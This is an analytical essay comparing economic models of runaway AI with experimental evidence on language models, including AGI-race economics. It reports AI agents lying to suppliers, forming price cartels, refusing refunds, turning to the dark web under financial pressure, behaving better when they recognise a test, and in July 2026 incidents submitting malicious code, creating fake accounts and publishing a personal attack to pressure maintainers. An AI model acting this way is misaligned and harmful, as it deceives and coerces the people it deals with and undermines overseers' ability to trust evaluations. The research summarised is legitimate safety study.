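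Most software has no such proof, so firms rely on tests and reviews. Murray writes in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that people struggle to review AI-written code line by line, and that firms often release it anyway. AI reviewers can read all of it, but they may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote it. AI agents can also exploit automated tests, as some did in PostTrainBench.

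Suppose an AI review costs 0.1 and the firm is liable for all harm. If the review catches 90 per cent of faults, the expected gain is 8.8, compared with 6 from the perfect human check. If the reviewer shares the first AI's blind spots and catches only 30 per cent, the gain is 2.2. A firm that expected the review to catch 90 per cent when it actually caught 30 would replace its human reviewers and do worse, although still better than with no check. The AI review is better than the human check if it catches more than about 65 per cent of faults.

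Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Ten independent reviewers that each catch 30 per cent of faults would together catch 97 per cent, while ten identical ones would still catch 30 per cent. Hadfield and Koh make a similar point about AI shopping agents. In a large market, the agents' mistakes barely affect prices if they are independent, because they average out, but a shared bias can distort prices. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI systems checking each other make strongly correlated errors, but do not estimate the correlation. A firm could reduce this correlation by using models from different developers, or by combining AI review with tests and formal proofs.

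The model also does not represent progress in automated checking well. It treats any check that a machine can perform, such as running a standard test, as part of the machine's work. Verification then includes only the checks that still need people, so it is scarce partly by definition.

In a 2026 Farsight interview, *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini says software is special because it has the fastest feedback and the most automated tests. He expects measurement to spread to work such as legal due diligence and medical triage. His exceptions are frontier research, where no correct answers exist to check against, politics and other fields that depend on social agreement, and deciding what is worth doing. *Redrawing the AI Map* distinguishes work that is hard to verify only because nobody has invested in the tools, an obstacle that better tools should remove, from work whose results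 take years. More computing can't make the ten-year effects of a drug or an economic policy appear sooner. A simulation might predict them, but people would then have to verify the simulation.

### A safe developer among unrestricted rivals

Even cheap and reliable checks would not stop a firm from selling a dangerous product that customers wanted. In *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (*Management Science*, 2025), Gans asked whether a developer with better motives could prevent this. He assumed that the risks of AGI are real, that safe AGI is possible, and that some funders would give up profit to provide it. He concluded that the developer could not prevent it even under these idealised conditions.

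Gans, in *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?*, a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, explains the order of events:

1. A socially minded developer and a for-profit firm race to build AGI.
2. The loser decides whether to pay for developing its own.
3. If both have AGI, they compete for users, who choose between safe AGI and an unrestricted version that can do harm.

The socially minded developer wants to minimize the use of unrestricted AGI but has to cover its costs. Suppose there are 100 users, and each uses only one product. Forty-five would pay 10 for unrestricted AGI or 4 for safe AGI. Another 45 would pay 4 for either. The last 10 would pay 7 for unrestricted AGI and nothing for safe AGI.

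A for-profit firm without competition would sell both versions, the safe one at 4 and the unrestricted one at 10, and earn 630. A socially minded developer in the same position would sell only the safe version and earn 360. The for-profit firm can therefore spend much more on winning the race. Even if the socially minded developer won, it could prevent unrestricted AGI only if a second developer could not expect to recover its costs. Gans thinks the for-profit firm is more likely to enter the market than to stay out.

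Once both have AGI, Gans expects the for-profit firm to sell only the unrestricted version. The table shows its best response to different prices for safe AGI.

| Price of safe AGI | Price of unrestricted AGI | Users of unrestricted AGI | Socially minded developer's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 45 | 180 |
| 0 | 6 | 55 | 0 |
| Pays each user just over 7 | No sales | 0 | About −700 |

At a price of 4, the safe product doesn't change how many people use unrestricted AGI. Giving the safe product away increases unrestricted use, because the for-profit firm cuts its price to keep its customers and attracts ten more. The socially minded developer can eliminate unrestricted use only by paying everyone to use the safe version.

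The first two rows illustrate the reasoning in the 2023 working paper *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, which concluded that the developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to limit unrestricted products. The last row is closer to the published version, in which limiting them is possible, but only at "a prohibitive financial cost". In both versions, the developer cannot stop the for-profit firm from reaching AGI first.

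Gans acknowledges that a socially minded developer might make safe products more readily available, and that for-profit firms could then sell them alongside unrestricted ones. His model leaves out other ways such a developer might help, such as sharing safety research or persuading governments to regulate. Regulation could change the result completely. In the example, liability of more than 10 per user would remove unrestricted AGI from the market, because nobody would pay enough to cover it. Gans concludes in the blog post that lasting safety would probably require a global, government-run project.

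In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about a cautious entrant if it is public. They find that its entry can improve welfare in some circumstances, as can mergers, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit to restraint. In their model, firms race for a large enough market even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that expects a rival to build AGI anyway has little reason to drop out, since it would still face the danger but give up its chance of winning.

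A public developer might not have to cover its costs from sales. If each user of unrestricted AGI caused an expected harm of 20, the 45 users in the first row would cause 900 in total, and a government could justify spending 700 to prevent it. A ban would achieve the same result without the payments, but only where the government could enforce it.

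## Whether current AI systems resemble the agent in the models

Gans's paperclip AI, Thompson's tax collector and the AI in Growiec and Prettner's growth model have different goals, but each has a single objective that never changes, pursues it consistently, and gathers resources because they help achieve it. The most capable AI systems today are language models, and nobody writes a permanent objective into them. Training on human text and rewarded tasks shapes how they behave, and users then tell them what to do. Since 2025, researchers have tested how far language models share these three features, and several accidents have added evidence.

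### Consistent choices

An economist can describe an agent as maximising something only if its choices are consistent. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has no utility function, because no numbers assigned to the three drinks could match those preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each model had to choose between two events at a time by answering "A" or "B".

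The largest models produced preference cycles in less than 1 per cent of sets of three events, compared with a quarter for a model choosing at random. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, whereas a strict maximiser would always name it.

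An agent can have a utility function without being a paperclip AI. Mazeika and colleagues found that the value AI models placed on different quantities of the same thing often fitted a logarithmic curve, so each extra unit was worth less to them than the last. In the earlier example, an AI with logarithmic values needed a 30 per cent chance of success before it would build a powerful successor, while Bostrom's machine needed only one in a hundred trillion.

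The language models also discount the future differently from the agents in economic theory. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between 1,000 dollars now and another sum up to five years later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then slowly. Suppose a dollar in *t* months is worth 1/(1 + 0.2*t*) dollars today. An agent with these values takes 1,000 dollars now over 1,150 next month, which is worth only 958 today. If both payments are a year further away, they are worth 294 and 319, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one but changes its mind when the time comes. The AIs in the growth and taxation models never change their minds in this way, because they discount the future at a constant rate.

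### The missing "no preference" option

*Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American lives. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on two scales. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

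A forced choice can make an indifferent agent look as if it has values. For example, a model might weigh all lives equally but, when it has to choose, pick the country that comes first in the alphabet. Its choices would never form a cycle, and a utility function would fit them perfectly. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, which corrects for a tendency to answer "A" but would not correct for a tendency to choose alphabetically.

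The neutral answer could be misleading too. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country when asked outright and still favour it across many separate choices. Developers also have good reason to train models to give the neutral answer. Khan and colleagues tested only one model on this question and used average ratings instead of fitted exchange rates. Their result casts serious doubt on the claim about nationality, but it doesn't explain why large models rank hundreds of unrelated events so consistently.

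Their other experiments raise a broader doubt about whether the values that AI models express are stable. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed the results by more than the typical difference between countries. When models compared job applicants' cover letters, asking them to explain their reasoning first also changed which cultural values they seemed to favour. By contrast, the agent in the economic models would give the same answer however the question was phrased.

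### Goals that change with the instructions

A system's goal could also change while it works. *Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of "goal drift" in simulated stock trading, where the goals of making profits and reducing emissions conflicted. Agents drifted further from their assigned goal when other parties pressured them and when they had first spent longer on an intermediate goal. Some drift was toward profit and some toward lower emissions, so a hidden preference for profit alone cannot explain it. Every model drifted less when its instructions were more emphatic.

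*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models resist drift better in the original test but can still drift because of the context they are given. In one experiment, the researchers changed an agent's standing instructions from maximising profit to an environmental goal halfway through. Models from the GPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash families switched at once, while other families varied widely. Agents almost always followed one of the two goals perfectly rather than mixing them.

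A paperclip AI would resist such a change of goal, because a future self with another goal would make fewer paperclips. The agents that switched at once did the opposite and followed their latest instructions. Agents that kept trading for profit look more like Bostrom's machine, but they may only have been continuing the pattern of their earlier trades. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the new goal with its record of past trades removed. An agent that had only been continuing the pattern should then adopt the new goal.

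### Balancing two goals

Copying may also explain the best-known evidence that language models can become runaway maximisers. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on simple tasks that required moderation. It ran each model on each task ten times, for 100 steps per run, and gave the model the full history of its actions and rewards.

In one task, both models had to keep a single level near a target by choosing how much to consume, while random changes moved the level up and down. Both mostly succeeded. In another task, they had to do the same for two independent levels, and both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. These failures often began after dozens of sensible steps.

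In the most extreme run that Pihlakas and Kuriakose print, GPT-4o mini began increasing its consumption of one good by five units at a time. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the level of the good was 10,984 above a target of 100. The model earned one point for each unit consumed and lost ten for each unit above the target once the excess passed ten, so in that step it gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

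An agent maximising its total score would have stopped consuming, so the model's behaviour differs from the paperclip story despite the resemblance. It also doesn't fit an agent that cared only about consumption, which could have asked for a million units at once because the task set no limit. Adding five each time looks more like continuing a series of numbers, a kind of self-imitation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose offer as one explanation. Another is that training has taught models to treat more as better whenever they are unsure.

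In a third task, the model divided ten units between two goods at each step, and additional units of a good earned fewer points as its total grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first good at every step after the tenth. By the last step, ten units of the first good earned about 0.9 points, while ten units of the second would have earned about 6.3. The imbalance also carried a large penalty. Telling models to balance the goods improved results but did not eliminate the failure.

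Two language models made opposite errors in a task about harvesting a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much for the resource to recover well, while GPT-4o mini let it reach its maximum and then took too little, repeating harvests of two, three and four units. GPT-4o mini's behavior does not fit an insatiable agent, which would not leave so much of the resource unharvested.

The study illustrates failures but doesn't report how often they occurred. Both AI models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of late 2026. Even so, the tests show a danger that the economic models leave out. A system could ruin something people value by repeating itself, even when the ruin serves no objective. A tax would not deter such a system, because the one in the tests ignored a penalty more than 300 times its reward.

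### Running a business for profit

Newer models have been much better than older ones at pursuing a single goal for a long time. The company Andon Labs tests this by having models run a simulated vending machine. In one run of the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock its machine, looked for a support team that did not exist, and announced by email that the business had closed. It then sent an emergency message about the continuing fees, which it called unauthorized.

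Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives each model 500 dollars and one simulated year. Suppliers may cheat or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The standing instructions tell the model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance". A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models keep working steadily to the end. The table combines average balances and conduct from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Some of the conduct comes from the "arena", a version where several models compete at the same location.

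| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

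Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up. For example, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. On another occasion, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices.

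These instructions resemble the bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, where the contractor stopped taking care because the bonus rewarded only speed. Only the bank balance counts towards the score, and the instructions don't list honesty. But the instructions can't be the whole explanation, because every model received them and GPT-6 Astra told no lies. It also earned the most, so a high score didn't require dishonesty. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, which a pure maximiser of its bank balance would do only if it expected to lose money by colluding.

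Developers have also not reduced misconduct steadily from one version to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 formed cartels and lied about paying refunds, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, did so less often, and earned less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiation returned in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Training evidently affects how much a model will do for profit.

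Cartels are a form of power, but their members in these games sometimes broke their agreements. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a July 2026 contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Economists would expect this of profit-seeking firms, since each member of a cartel gains by undercutting the others. This behavior also means that AIs with the same goal won't automatically act together against people.

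### Resources, power and shutdown

A profit-seeking agent would be expected to take resources by harmful means when doing so is profitable. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents running small simulated businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent uses to recover its losses, and that the agents often made harmful choices, such as turning to the dark web. They repeated the experiments in December 2026 with 16 newer models.

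This is weaker evidence of a fixed appetite for money than it may seem. A person who panics after a loss may behave the same way, and a model's training data describes many such people. A calculating agent might also do so, because a business about to go bankrupt has little left to lose. But a calculating agent would presumably use harmful tools in good times too if they were profitable enough, so comparing rich and poor agents facing the same choice would be more informative.

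AIs running real businesses have so far gained few resources from them. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AIs think up businesses and try to make money from real customers. Among the businesses listed, Same Day Funeral Programs had made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up had made four sales and lost $177. New businesses often lose money at first, but an AI that starts with nothing and cannot earn money would fail Gans's test of paying for power as it goes.

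Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value power itself by scoring each event for how much power it would give an AI. Models moderately favoured events that gave them power without coercion. Larger models tended to dislike gaining power by coercion, although some capable ones did not. Larger models were also more opposed to hypothetical futures in which their own preferences had reversed, especially when the reversal affected a strong preference. This matches the prediction that agents will protect their goals, but the researchers stress that the models had not actively resisted any change.

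A test of resistance to shutdown needs careful wording. A model told to finish ten tasks, and then told that the computer will switch off after the fifth, may block the shutdown to protect itself or just to finish all ten. Testers can separate the two motives by stating that the shutdown takes priority. A model that was only confused by conflicting orders should then comply, whereas Bostrom's machine would not. A threat can be just as ambiguous. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines whether models still protect living systems when the instructions set a quota, threaten to decommission the model or make one measure its sole objective. A model that stops protecting them under threat could be trying to preserve itself, but one that does so when given a sole objective could simply be obeying instructions.

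### The attacks of July 2026

Some of the most worrying conduct happened outside simulations. On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had targeted real people and organisations. It counted 19 unauthorised actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

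The conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its safeguards against cyberattacks. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI said these conditions do not reflect commercial use of Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. A model asked to hack something is also more likely to hack than one doing a company's accounts.

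A model may also attack a real target because it mistakes the target for part of an exercise. That could explain four other incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic writes that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but that a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched its transcripts, using Claude to review 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

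Coercion has also occurred in ordinary use. Anthropic (2026) describes a case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an autonomous agent's code. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. In the paperclip argument, an AI harms people because they are in the way of its goal, and this agent treated a person as an obstacle over something as minor as a code contribution. But it may also have been imitating the many people who have responded to rejection this way online.

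### A fixed goal or a followed instruction?

Someone who thinks this evidence supports the economic models can argue that most of them do not depend on where the objective came from. Bostrom's AI makes paperclips because somebody told it to. A system that is told to maximise its bank balance, and lies because the instruction leaves out honesty, already behaves like the machine in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. The improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's imaginary closure to GPT-6 Astra's year of steady trading also suggests that inconsistency will protect people less as models improve.

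The opposing reading is that an instruction lasts only until someone replaces it. Agents that switch from pursuing profit to protecting the environment as soon as their instructions change show no sign of the lasting goal that makes a paperclip AI dangerous. Their misconduct varies with the wording, the context and the version of the model, and some of it, as in BioBlue, doesn't serve any goal. On present evidence, this reading explains more of the experiments. The AISI incident is still worrying under this reading, because a model that targets real people while carrying out a task can do harm without any lasting goal.

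Tests may soon become less useful for answering this question, because models increasingly recognise them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice calls these results, from a couple of days' work, very tentative. In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company did not report whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

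Bostrom expects a misaligned AI to behave well until it is strong enough not to need to, so a deceptive model would behave as well as an aligned one in a test it recognised. Fable 5.2's year running a vending machine in a benchmark doesn't look like clever deception, though. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it recalled details of the benchmark from a paper and suspected that a supplier's closure and customers' complaints were part of the test. It placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and finished twelfth. An agent that cared only about its final balance would have used what it remembered to earn more.
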